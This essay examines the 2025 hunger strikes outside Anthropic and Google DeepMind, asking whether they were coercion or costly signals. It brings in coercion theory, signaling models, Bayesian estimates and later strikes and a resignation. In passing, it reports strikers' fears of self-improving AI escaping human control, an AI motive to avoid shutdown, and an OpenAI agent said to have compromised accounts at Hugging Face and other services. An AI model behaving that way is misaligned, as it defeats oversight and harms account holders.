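# The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind: coercion or costly signal?

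## The strikes of September 2025 and what the strikers asked for

In September 2025, four men went on hunger strike to protest the race to build ever more powerful artificial intelligence. Guido Reichstadter, an activist, fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Samuel Shadrach joined from India, livestreaming his fast on YouTube. All four thought that advanced AI might kill everyone and that the companies building it were moving too fast to prevent this.

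Both companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Former OpenAI executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company says it puts special weight on safety research. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both companies are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all mental tasks. The strikers also spoke of superintelligence, by which they meant AI that is better than all humans at those tasks.

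A hunger strike is a public refusal of food, made as a protest and usually tied to a demand. People who debated the 2025 strikes, many of whom shared the strikers' fears, disagreed about what kind of act they were. Some called them coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse, rather than by persuading them. If a chief executive gives in to avoid being blamed for a striker's death, he has been given no new reason to think AI is dangerous. Others called them a costly signal, an act that credibly conveys a belief or trait because people without it would not find the act worth the hardship. Someone who privately thought AI was harmless would have little reason to go weeks without food over it. A commenter in the forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* listed both as purposes of hunger strikes in general, and a single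 fast can serve both. How well each description fits these strikes therefore depends largely on how long each man meant to go on, what would have made him stop, and whether he was prepared to die.

### The four fasts

Reichstadter, who was 45, had run a jewelry business in Florida. According to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), he put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. He founded Stop AI, which campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence through non-violent civil resistance. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reports that police had arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that he expected to go on trial that same month. In April 2022 he had fasted for about two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate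 emergency.

He last ate at dinner on August 31, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, and on September 1 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street. (Zhou starts counting the days one day later.) On the board he had written the day of the strike and "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He took water, electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, and he named no end date. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) says the fast lasted 30 days, considerably longer than the other two outside company offices.

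Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud in France, studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center that closed in 2024. He later made a podcast on AI safety, a documentary on American AI policy and short videos on the same subject. He began his strike on September 5 and said in his public statement that he was there in support of Reichstadter, but Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that nobody had coordinated the protests ahead of time. Trazzi's statement set no end date either, but on September 11, his seventh day, he announced that he was stopping. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to end the fast.

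Sheremet, a student who had traveled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi a couple of days into the London strike, carried on alone. He had said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* reports that he ended his fast on September 23, after 16 days.

The same article gives the fullest press account of Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru who graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 2023 and completed a course in machine-learning safety under the researcher Dan Hendrycks. He started in mid-September. In his first post, *Day 1 fasting livestream in protest of superintelligent AI*, he committed to at least seven days, and he later raised the minimum to 18. He was on day 13 when ThePrint covered him. He was the most explicit of the four about his limits. He wrote that he would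 not fast to death, and might consider it only if he thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a year. He was just as open about wanting attention. When asked why he was not outside a laboratory, he said he would go if someone dealt with his visa and gave him $20,000.

Two of the four strikers had said publicly roughly when they would eat again, whatever the companies did. Reichstadter had given no such date and said he would fast until he got an answer from one man, whom he named.

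### Why they feared extinction

The strikers were concerned about future AI systems more than existing ones. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), Trazzi says he did not believe the models of the day could directly cause a catastrophe. He worried about AI that can automate its own research and development. Such a system could build a more capable successor, which could build another, with no human overseeing the steps. This process might eventually produce an AI vastly better than any person at, for example, engineering viruses. He thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to automate its own research before 2030.

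Reichstadter put more weight on control. He told Wilkins that no company had a practical plan for controlling systems that exceed human abilities in every important respect. He also thought no one could say when such a system would appear. He told Zhou that the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers", and that a society that waits for clear proof of danger may get it too late to act. The extracts in *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* record two ways he thought things could then go wrong: malicious people could use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, or AI could, without any single attack, gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and absorb the resources humans need to live.

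Shadrach described a superintelligence that can make and carry out long-range plans, and that escapes human control and builds its own society. He also feared, separately from extinction, that whoever controlled such a system might rule everyone else. In *Samuel Shadrach interviewed*, he put the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 at 40 to 50 percent or more, and thought any life plan that ignored this was a bad one.

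These forecasts are contestable, and the strikers knew that strangers had no particular reason to trust them, so they relied on what the builders of AI had said themselves. In 2023 Amodei and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside many researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize. In an interview the same year Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. That estimate covers more than human extinction, but Reichstadter quoted it against him. He complained that a man who believed this and kept building was risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic's technology was something "their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", along with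 his children's lives.

### The demands

On the first day of his protest, Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the security guard in Anthropic's lobby. In it he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything he could to stop the race that Anthropic had joined. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted him to come and explain in person what gave him the right to put society in danger. The San Francisco Standard also lists a demand that Anthropic use its resources to bring about a halt through international negotiation. His public statement also addressed the company's directors and employees, and called on them to repair the harm that AI had already done and make sure the public understood the danger.

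Anthropic would have had to give up its whole business, frontier AI, to meet the main demand, whereas the fallback would have taken Amodei an hour. Reichstadter seems to have regarded the fallback as enough to end the fast. He told Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," and The San Francisco Standard reported that he would continue until Amodei agreed to a meeting.

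Trazzi asked Hassabis for a single public statement that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier AI models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so, a commitment called a conditional pause. Sheremet made the same request in the same words. The reasoning is that no company wants to stop first because it would fall behind its competitors. A conditional promise avoids that risk because it binds a company only when all the others have made it too. Trazzi argued that a coordinated pause would become feasible if enough chief executives made this promise publicly.

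In his statement he asked for a promise to halt *development*, but he told Business Insider that he wanted DeepMind to promise not to *release* any more frontier models. A company that promised only not to release models could still train them and use them internally for AI research, which was what frightened him most. His written statement is the better guide to what he wanted because it fits his argument.

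Press reports have sometimes conflated the San Francisco and London demands. The San Francisco Standard, for instance, reported that both men asked for a halt if other companies also paused. Reichstadter attached no such condition, and doing so would have fit poorly with his views. In the interview *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he says that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, whereas Pause AI, another protest group, he says, opposes building it until someone can do so safely.

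Shadrach instead wanted the United States and China to sign a binding treaty to halt work on superintelligence, a demand no company could have met.

| Striker | Place | Length and stated terms | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | About 30 days; no end date | That Amodei stop development and work to end the race, or else explain himself in person |
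| Michaël Trazzi | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 7 days; no end date, stopped on medical advice | That Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause |
| Denys Sheremet | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 16 days; had announced one to three weeks | The same as Trazzi's |
| Samuel Shadrach | Livestream from India | At least 18 days planned; would not fast to death | A treaty between the United States and China |

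### Why Anthropic

Reichstadter's decision to protest outside Anthropic puzzled people because the company had a reputation for being more safety-conscious than the other leading AI companies, and its chief executive talked about the dangers of AI more than most of his rivals did. In a comment on Reichstadter's announcement, Trazzi gave several reasons for thinking Anthropic was the better target, though he granted that at first glance it would make more sense to protest outside the most reckless company.

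Some of Trazzi's reasons were practical. Stop AI members had already chained themselves to OpenAI's building, and he expected that OpenAI would have had Reichstadter removed sooner. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were much more likely to agree to a meeting. His other reasons concerned the people at Anthropic. Many employees there care about safety, so a starving man at the entrance would start arguments in the office that he might not start elsewhere. Trazzi believed that such employees and Amazon had been the two main pressures on Anthropic when it was deciding what to say about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models. And because Amodei had spoken so often about the risks, he would look inconsistent if he treated the protester badly. Finally, Trazzi guessed that a strike which began at Anthropic would spread to other laboratories, and within days he started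 the next one himself.

This mostly means that a hunger strike works best on people who already half agree with the striker. Reichstadter seems to have thought so too. On a video call with Sheremet, he retold the Genesis story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if it holds ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. An awkward consequence is that the company with the most conscientious staff gets the protest, rather than one that cares less. Reichstadter, however, did not accept that Anthropic's concern showed in its conduct, and pointed to how quickly it had scaled up its operations. The company had just raised about $13 billion to develop AI further.

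### How the companies responded

Amodei did not meet Reichstadter or answer his letter during the strike, and Hassabis did not make the statement that Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for. Anthropic made no public comment. Google DeepMind told The Verge that there would be different views on a fast-moving technology, that it believed AI could advance science and improve billions of lives, and that safety and responsible governance had always been among its top priorities. It did not take up the conditional pause. UnHerd wrote in February 2026 that neither company had responded, which is true only of the strikers' demands.

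Individual employees were friendlier. Trazzi wrote that passers-by who offered him support included people from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. In San Francisco, a construction worker with a job in Anthropic's building brought Reichstadter a bottle of water.

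## The charge of coercion and the objection to risking one's life

Suppose Amodei had promised on the twentieth day of Reichstadter's fast to stop building AI, because he felt guilty about a father starving outside his office or feared the headlines if the man collapsed. Someone who wanted Anthropic to build faster could have put him under the same pressure by fasting on the same sidewalk. A company that gave in to fasts would be letting whoever was most willing to go hungry decide what it does, whether or not they were right.

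Officials who face hunger strikes in prison often make this charge. *The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas 2023), a philosophical defense of the tactic, quotes an Australian immigration minister who in 2015 spoke of "what is essentially emotional blackmail." He said that if he gave in, hundreds or thousands more people would start fasting the next day.

Critics of the 2025 strikes do not seem to have used that phrase. Mikhail Samin, who shares the strikers' fear of AI and had talked to Reichstadter before his fast, came closest. He wrote that hunger strikes are "optimized hard specifically for painting someone as a villain", since the target appears to have chosen to let a person suffer or die. He thought other protesters mostly attack a particular decision and do not necessarily want the public to see the people behind it as evil. Trazzi replied that he had never presented Hassabis as a villain.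 Samin agreed that his criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter, but said a hunger strike was a poor choice for anyone who did not want the target to look like a villain after refusing.

Another commenter asked how anyone could accuse a company of risking human extinction without making its leaders look villainous. That is a fair reply, because a speech or leaflet making the same accusation would also make them look bad. But a hunger strike adds a second accusation, that the executive is letting the striker starve. An executive could fairly resent the second accusation even if he deserved the first, since he never asked the striker to stop eating.

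### What counts as coercion

Most recent philosophical work on coercion follows an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) calls this the "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with using threats to put pressure on another person's will. Roughly, the coercer says he will do something if the target refuses, this makes refusing less attractive, and the target gives in at least partly to avoid it. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* points out that Nozick thought coercion occurred only if the target gave in. Amodei and Hassabis did not, so by his definition the strikers did not coerce them. This is a weak defense, though, because the strikers may still have attempted coercion, just as someone can attempt blackmail and fail.

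Whether the strikers attempted coercion depends on whether they made a threat. A threat leaves the target worse off than he would otherwise be, and philosophers disagree about what "otherwise" means. Nozick compared the threatened outcome with the normal and expected course of events. By that standard a hunger strike looks like a threat, since people don't normally starve themselves outside the office. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection to this standard and gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The increase leaves his customers worse off than before, although he has only made them a poorer offer.

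A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* is closer to a hunger strike. Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee. At least one theorist accepts that Smith is coercing Jones. A hunger striker likewise does something to himself that the target dislikes, and offers to stop if the target meets his demands.

Anyone who finds that verdict absurd may prefer the moral baseline defended by Alan Wertheimer and several others, on which a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the target worse off than he has a right to be. Amodei has no right to have a stranger eat, so Reichstadter did not threaten him by refusing food. Perhaps Amodei does have a right not to be blamed for a death he did not cause, in which case a narrower charge of coercion remains. Wertheimer allowed that the correct baseline depends on what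 is at issue.

Delmas thinks that threatening to starve oneself to pressure someone is coercive, but not necessarily wrong. A mugger demands your money or your life, whereas the hunger striker, as she puts it, demands "your money or my life". That threat would be puzzling if its target had no stake in the striker's life. It works in prisons because the authorities have a duty to keep prisoners alive and healthy, which a starving prisoner makes hard to fulfil. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such duty to the men outside their offices. The strikers could only appeal to the consciences of people at the companies and put pressure on the companies' reputations, which gave them much less leverage.

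Mohandas Gandhi distinguished persuasive fasts from coercive ones by whom they addressed. According to Delmas, he considered the prison strikes of English suffragettes and Irish republicans tantamount to blackmail, and his own fasts pleas to fellow Indians. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In September 1932, Gandhi fasted in prison against a British plan to give Dalits, then called untouchables, separate elections for their own representatives. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who had argued for separate elections, gave them up within days and later condemned the fast as coercion. A plea to people who care about the person fasting can put more pressure on them than a threat would put on an enemy. This is a problem for Reichstadter, who chose Anthropic partly because he hoped to find sympathetic people there.

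### How far the 2025 strikers made threats

Reichstadter came closest to coercion. He set no end date and tied the end of his fast to Amodei's answer. He also left open how far he would go, which an executive could reasonably have heard as a risk of death. But he stopped after about 30 days without an answer. His smaller demand, for a meeting and a justification, was also unusual for a coercer, because fear might bring Amodei to a meeting but could not give him a good justification.

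Trazzi set no date either, but he told Samin that he was watching his health, that medics near King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency, and that he considered the fast relatively safe so far. Sheremet had announced a fast of one to three weeks, so Hassabis could have ended it sooner by agreeing, but it would not have gone past three weeks if he refused. One commenter called this "unambiguously not a threat to starve oneself to death". Shadrach had ruled out fasting to death under the conditions he saw, and because he was asking two governments for a treaty, his fast did not put pressure on any particular person.

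How much the target would lose by complying matters too, because a target can ignore weak pressure more easily when it would have to give up a lot. No company would give up its whole business to spare one protester, but it might well make a statement. One commenter thought DeepMind would lose little or nothing by agreeing to the conditional pause, since the other companies would not agree and DeepMind would never have to stop. Samin drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that a promise that never takes effect does not help much. He would have preferred the strikers to ask DeepMind to call on the US government to stop everyone. The London demand's modesty both strengthens and weakens the coercion charge, because mild pressure could plausibly have extracted the promise, but DeepMind would have lost very little by making it.

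### The dilemma put to Trazzi

Before Trazzi began his hunger strike, a commenter had told him that the game theory did not work. The commenter argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi whether or not he was willing to die, and that his death would make the world worse because he could have contributed more alive.

The commenter did not explain why DeepMind should refuse to yield even to a man who was prepared to die, but the Australian minister's worry suggests a reason. A company known to yield would attract more hunger strikers, some with terrible demands. If it never yields, nobody has a reason to start a fast to coerce it.

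The commenter summarized Trazzi's theory of change as the idea that if he did this, other people might too. Another participant thought this a weak response, because the companies could also ignore recruits who were unwilling to die, and if the recruits were willing, Trazzi would have drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. This critic thought that even a dozen people prepared to die on DeepMind's steps would probably fail, because the government would intervene or the public would dismiss them as cranks.

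The argument is convincing against anyone who plans to force a company to act by threatening to die. But it overlooks the pressure that a striker who fully intends to survive can still apply. Well short of death, a striker can faint, waste away and appear in the newspapers for a month, and each further day may embarrass the company a little more.

A policy of ignoring hunger strikes also doesn't require a company to reject whatever the strikers ask for. If a conditional pause was a good idea before Trazzi began his strike outside DeepMind, it was still a good idea afterward. But the strike gave Hassabis a new reason to avoid one, since agreeing would have looked like surrender.

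The commenter who posed the dilemma did not think it mattered much that the threat was empty, because nobody seemed to expect Trazzi to starve to death. But in that case, the fast could hardly have frightened DeepMind. Critics therefore cannot easily argue both that the strikes were empty threats and that they were seriously coercive. The forum commenter who had listed attention and coercion as the two purposes of a hunger strike saw this and ruled out coercion at once in Reichstadter's case, but objected to the fast on other grounds.

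### Whether the danger would justify coercion

Defenders can point out that the strikers bore the physical hardship themselves and that the companies were free to ignore them, as they mostly did. These points make the pressure milder, but they don't show that there was none. Reichstadter went further, telling Wilkins that the companies had no right to be "consciously endangering" everyone's lives. If the companies were doing that, a month of embarrassing them was a mild way to resist.

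This reply defends coercion instead of denying it, and Delmas suggests a way to assess such defenses. She thinks a prison hunger strike is easier to justify if it gives the authorities a new reason to do something they already have reason to do, such as provide adequate healthcare. It is presumptively unjustified if it demands something they should not have to do, such as provide a better video game console, which the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik went on hunger strike to get. Whether stopping frontier AI is more like the healthcare or the console depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. People who think the danger is small will see the fasts as unfair pressure, and people who think it is large will hardly mind them, so judging the coercion requires taking a side in the argument about AI that the strikers were trying to win.

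Even someone who accepts the danger might say that coercion should be a last resort. Delmas defends a right to hunger strike for prisoners, who depend on their jailers for everything and often have no effective way to complain. In public places, she says, strikers need only the ordinary right to protest. Detention Landscapes, a website on immigration detention, cites the political theorist Guy Aitchison's related view that the right is a "surrogate" for political participation, which detainees lack. Reichstadter and Trazzi could publish and lobby, and both had already campaigned a good deal. They could answer that none of this gave them any say in what a private company builds, but the same is true of nearly everyone who dislikes what a company does.

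### Elliot Callender's fast

On November 23, 2026, another hunger striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI building better AI, which Trazzi had feared a year earlier. By November 2026, RSI had become less hypothetical. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, notes that Anthropic said in a filing that month that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against RSI. A photograph from the eighth day shows Callender with a sign telling Anthropic to stop doing "Really Stupid Idea".

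He was far more explicit about his terms than Reichstadter had been. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), he listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast.

| Who could bring it about | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product |
| Anthropic | Halt all AI research, development and training, and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty |
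| Governments | Ratify a treaty that halts further AI development |
| Governments | Use executive powers, in California or federally, to halt RSI within the country |
| Callender | Decide that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition |
| Researchers | Produce a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions |
| Nobody in particular | A collapse of civil infrastructure that lasts more than 72 hours |
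| Nobody in particular | His health deteriorates past limits he has set |

The warning was the easiest of these for Anthropic to grant. It would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, and how long researchers have discussed extinction risk. It would also have to mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts at the AI platform Hugging Face and three other services. TechSpot points out that Anthropic had already warned investors in its stock market prospectus that AI could end humanity. A label on every product is more conspicuous than a paragraph in a prospectus, but the company would not have had to say anything it didn't believe.

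*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days "to pressure them". This is the clearest statement of coercive intent from any of the strikers. He made a demand that was easy to meet and said that refusing it would bring bad press. He also planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic gave in, so an executive would have been right to worry that one concession would invite the next fast.

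Callender had promised to stop if his health got too bad, so he was threatening publicity, not his own death. Journalists, unions and boycott organizers threaten publicity every day. If newspapers criticized Anthropic because the public thought its products needed a warning, that would be ordinary democratic pressure. The charge of coercion fits better if the company gave in only to avoid being blamed for Callender's hunger.

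Callender said that Sky Parker had joined him on the second day for a planned four-day fast, which made no threat. On Thanksgiving, several sympathizers sat with him around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Callender was still fasting on December 2, his tenth day.

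### Risking one's own life

Samin's other objection would apply even if the strikers had put no pressure on anyone. "Our movement does not need martyrs," he wrote. He argued that the strikers would be more useful if they ate, slept and thought clearly, and that their own lives were part of what the movement was trying to save. He did not oppose every such risk, and said he would give his own life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. But he thought that most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken. He wanted the community to presume that a person has miscalculated when others who share that person's values think the sacrifice will achieve nothing.

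One commenter replied, "I'm willing to die to prevent human extinction," and added that "the math is trivial." The arithmetic itself is simple. About eight billion people are alive, so if only they count, a death that lowered the chance of extinction by one in eight billion would save one life on average, and any larger reduction would save more lives than the one lost. The commenter also argued that the duty not to gamble with lives mostly doesn't apply when the life is one's own, citing medical ethics, which treats researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case.

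This arithmetic does not quite answer Samin. It shows that a tiny reduction in risk would be enough, but a fast might produce no reduction, or might even raise the risk if it made the cause look unhinged or removed someone who would have done useful work for decades. A third commenter argued that people have martyred themselves uselessly often enough to justify a flat rule against it, because the calculation always seems favorable to the person making it. That is a good argument against fasting to death, but a weaker one against a fast of one or two weeks with a doctor's advice, where the likely harm is discomfort and lost time.

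*Thoughts on Hunger Strikes* discusses a similar objection to earlier Irish hunger strikers, the common British complaint that they were wrong to take their own lives for political ends. It proposes testing moral principles by whether the people who cite them apply them consistently. Few people condemn a firefighter for entering a burning building. Those who admire him but deplore the hunger striker are probably objecting to the poor chance of success, not to the risk itself.

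The danger of a hunger strike depends heavily on its length. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 survived for between 46 and 73 days. Reichstadter's 30 days fell well short of that range, and Callender's 40 or more would approach it. Serious harm can come earlier, because the body's thiamine (vitamin B1) lasts only a few weeks, and without it a person can suffer permanent brain damage. Eating again is also dangerous, because sudden nourishment moves phosphate and potassium from the blood into the cells, which can disturb the heart. Under British clinical guidelines, a patient who has eaten little or nothing for more than ten days is at high risk of this. Of the four men who fasted in 2025, only Trazzi stopped before that point, and he had already fainted.

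Hunger strikes are safer with the precautions physicians recommend: vitamins (which Reichstadter took), close monitoring, and help with eating again. But strikers do not always get this care, even in institutions with doctors on hand. Delmas cites a study of French prisons in which about 91 percent of hunger strikers had no help when they resumed eating.

Other people may copy a striker without taking the same care. The forum commenter who had ruled out coercion in Reichstadter's case reported the post about his strike to the moderators, fearing that attention would encourage others to harm themselves too. The commenter also suspected that such fasts serve partly to show loyalty to fellow radicals. Machin describes something similar more favorably in *Performances of Death*. She argues that the suffragette Marion Wallace-Dunlop's 1909 hunger strike helped create the identity of the disciplined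 "true suffragette" and could inspire solidarity as well as put moral pressure on opponents.

Both were right to expect that a fast could attract imitators. Trazzi said he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then followed Trazzi. Trazzi counted this influence in favor of the strikes, but it also gave him some responsibility for the health of anyone who followed him. Sheremet kept fasting for days after doctors had told Trazzi to stop.

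## The reply that a costly act shows seriousness

In October 2025, the month after the strikes, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults surveyed by YouGov said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that in the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, since a helpful product can also be dangerous. But someone who hears that half the country fears AI will destroy humanity, and sees hardly anyone acting on that fear, may well conclude that people don't really mean it.

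In an interview on day 16 of his fast, Reichstadter said that many of the people he talked to on the street told him straight away that AI was going to kill everyone. He wanted them to act on that belief. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," he had written in a post that The San Francisco Standard quoted.

When activists say AI will probably kill everyone within a few years but go on living as usual, listeners may suspect them of exaggerating. Defenders of the strikes thought that refusing food for weeks would remove this suspicion. When Shadrach announced his fast in India, one reader asked what could move any decision-maker if the striker did not intend to die. Another replied that the fast was "a costly signal that he deeply believes ASI will kill us all" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This defender did not expect the fast by itself to change any company's policy, but thought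 that a man suffering on purpose would make people wonder why, and so draw attention to the arguments.

### When a fast separates the sincere from the insincere

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard model of costly signals in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and anyone can claim to be able. In Spence's simplest case, employers would pay able workers 2 and the others 1, so being taken for able is worth 1. Education comes more easily to able workers, so an amount that costs them 0.75 costs the others 1.5. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with that much education, only able workers will find it worth getting. Education then identifies able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

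Hunger presumably hurts sincere and insincere people about equally, so for a hunger strike it is simpler to keep the cost the same for everyone and let the value of the act differ. Call the cost c, the value of fasting to a sincere person V_s, and its value to an insincere person V_i. The fast separates them only when

V_i < c < V_s

If fasting is worth more than c to both, both will fast, and an observer learns nothing from it. If it is worth less than c to both, neither will fast.

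A sincere person can find a fast worthwhile without expecting it to succeed. Reichstadter said in the interview that he couldn't live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster". By that account, the fast eased his conscience whatever Amodei did, and someone who thought AI was harmless would not have had that reason to fast.

A fast becomes weaker evidence of sincerity the more a movement honors its hunger strikers, because an insincere person might fast for the admiration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardship of a two-week fast counts as 10 and a sincere person values the fast at 15. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger but would enjoy being in the newspapers might value it at 4, so he stays home. If admiration from other activists is worth another 8 to him, the fast is worth 12 and he goes ahead.

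Shadrach wrote that more subscribers would help him individually as well as the cause. A sincere person can want subscribers too, but his statement makes personal gain harder to rule out as a motive. That motive fits Reichstadter less well, because he had put his jewelry career on hold three years before his fast at Anthropic.

A fast may also signal loyalty to fellow activists, as one forum commenter suspected. According to the review *Religion and Morality*, researchers who apply signaling theory to ritual similarly see costly rites as hard-to-fake signs of commitment to the group. Such loyalty might keep a striker fasting even if he began to doubt the forecasts.

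Shorter and safer fasts are weaker signals because they lower c, so more insincere people will find the act worthwhile. People fast for a few days to lose weight or observe a religious holiday. The defense is also in tension with the medical advice, since the vitamins and check-ups that protect a striker make his fast somewhat less impressive. Sacrifices that don't damage health, such as giving up money or a career, avoid this problem.

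### From sincerity to truth

People vary too much for any fast to separate the serious from the unserious perfectly, but Bayes' rule shows how far a fast should shift an observer's opinion. The observer starts with the odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

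Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 2, that a striker sincerely believes AI is likely to kill everyone. If a sincere person is 20 times more likely than an insincere one to go on such a fast, the fast raises the odds to 60 to 2, or a probability of about 97 percent.

He may be sincere and still be wrong. Suppose the same listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. Many people sincerely expect disasters whether or not they are coming, so a stranger's sincere belief may be only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is high as if it isn't. A well-informed insider's belief should depend more on the facts, so suppose it is twice as likely if the risk is high.

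| Question | Estimate before | How many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is yes | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the striker sincere? | 60% | 20 | about 97% |
| Is the risk high, given a stranger's sincere belief? | 20% | 1.1 | about 22% |
| Is the risk high, given an insider's sincere belief? | 20% | 2 | about 33% |

The 22 percent is an upper limit for one striker, because it already assumes that the listener is certain of the stranger's sincerity. Another month without food could not raise it. If four strangers had reached the same belief independently, the estimate would rise to about 27 percent, but the 2025 strikers relied on many of the same expert warnings, so their agreement raises it by less.

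Samin objected that the public needs to hear scientists' reasons for concern, and that people learn from a hunger strike only that someone is afraid. He is right about the strike's value as evidence. Two percentage points is a small shift for weeks of hunger, and a good argument could move a listener much further. Trazzi had worked on AI safety and Shadrach had taken a course in it, so their views deserve more weight than a random passer-by's, but neither had seen the companies' unreleased models.

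The strikers, though, pointed to experts' warnings rather than asking anyone to take their word for it. If the fast leads a passer-by to read what Hinton or Amodei has said, it has achieved its purpose, even though it is almost worthless as evidence. Samin's objection then becomes a practical one about how many people read the reasons and how many dismiss the striker as a crank.

By the same method, not fasting is only weak evidence of insincerity. In the interview, Reichstadter addressed why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, was not on hunger strike, saying that people "can find many different reasons not to do things". Suppose one in 50 sincere believers would fast, and one in 1,000 insincere people. Learning that an activist is not fasting should then lower the estimated probability that he is sincere from 60 percent to about 59.5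 percent. Most sincere people don't fast, often because they think it won't help.

### Whether costly acts persuade people

What observers actually conclude from a costly act, as opposed to what they should conclude, is an empirical question. The usual starting point is a 2009 paper by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on what he called credibility-enhancing displays. *Explaining costly religious practices* describes one of his examples, in which someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe to eat is more believable if he eats them. Henrich modeled how a belief and the practice it justifies spread together through a population, to explain why costly practices sometimes become common.

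According to *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, the psychological idea behind the theory is that people protect themselves from deception by paying more attention to claims that a speaker backs with behavior that is hard to fake. The paper also cites a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, which is probably the best test outside religion. They looked at a program in 58 American towns in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbors to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the program themselves recruited about 63 percent more households than those who had not.

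Those volunteers might have been keener or better at persuading people. So the researchers also ran survey experiments with about 1,800 participants, randomly assigning which kind of volunteer each participant read about. The effect appeared again, and it seemed to work through what participants thought the volunteer believed about solar panels. The strikes' defenders had the same mechanism in mind.

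Much of the other research is about religion and relies on surveys. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, for example, uses data from the International Social Survey Programme to re-examine earlier work on how people come to believe. Researchers can't easily use surveys like this to separate the effect of watching parents make sacrifices for their faith from the other effects of growing up in a devout home.

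None of these studies tested hunger strikes, and the solar result applies to them only partly. A volunteer with panels on his roof is doing what he asks his neighbors to do, whereas Reichstadter was not asking the public to fast. A closer match to the volunteer would be someone who thinks that building frontier AI is reckless and stops building it. The mushroom eater also provides some direct evidence about mushrooms by surviving, while a striker's survival shows nothing about AI. Observers probably saw the 2025 strikers as more sincere than people who only talk, but the research gives much less reason to think that observers came to share the strikers' fears.

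### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

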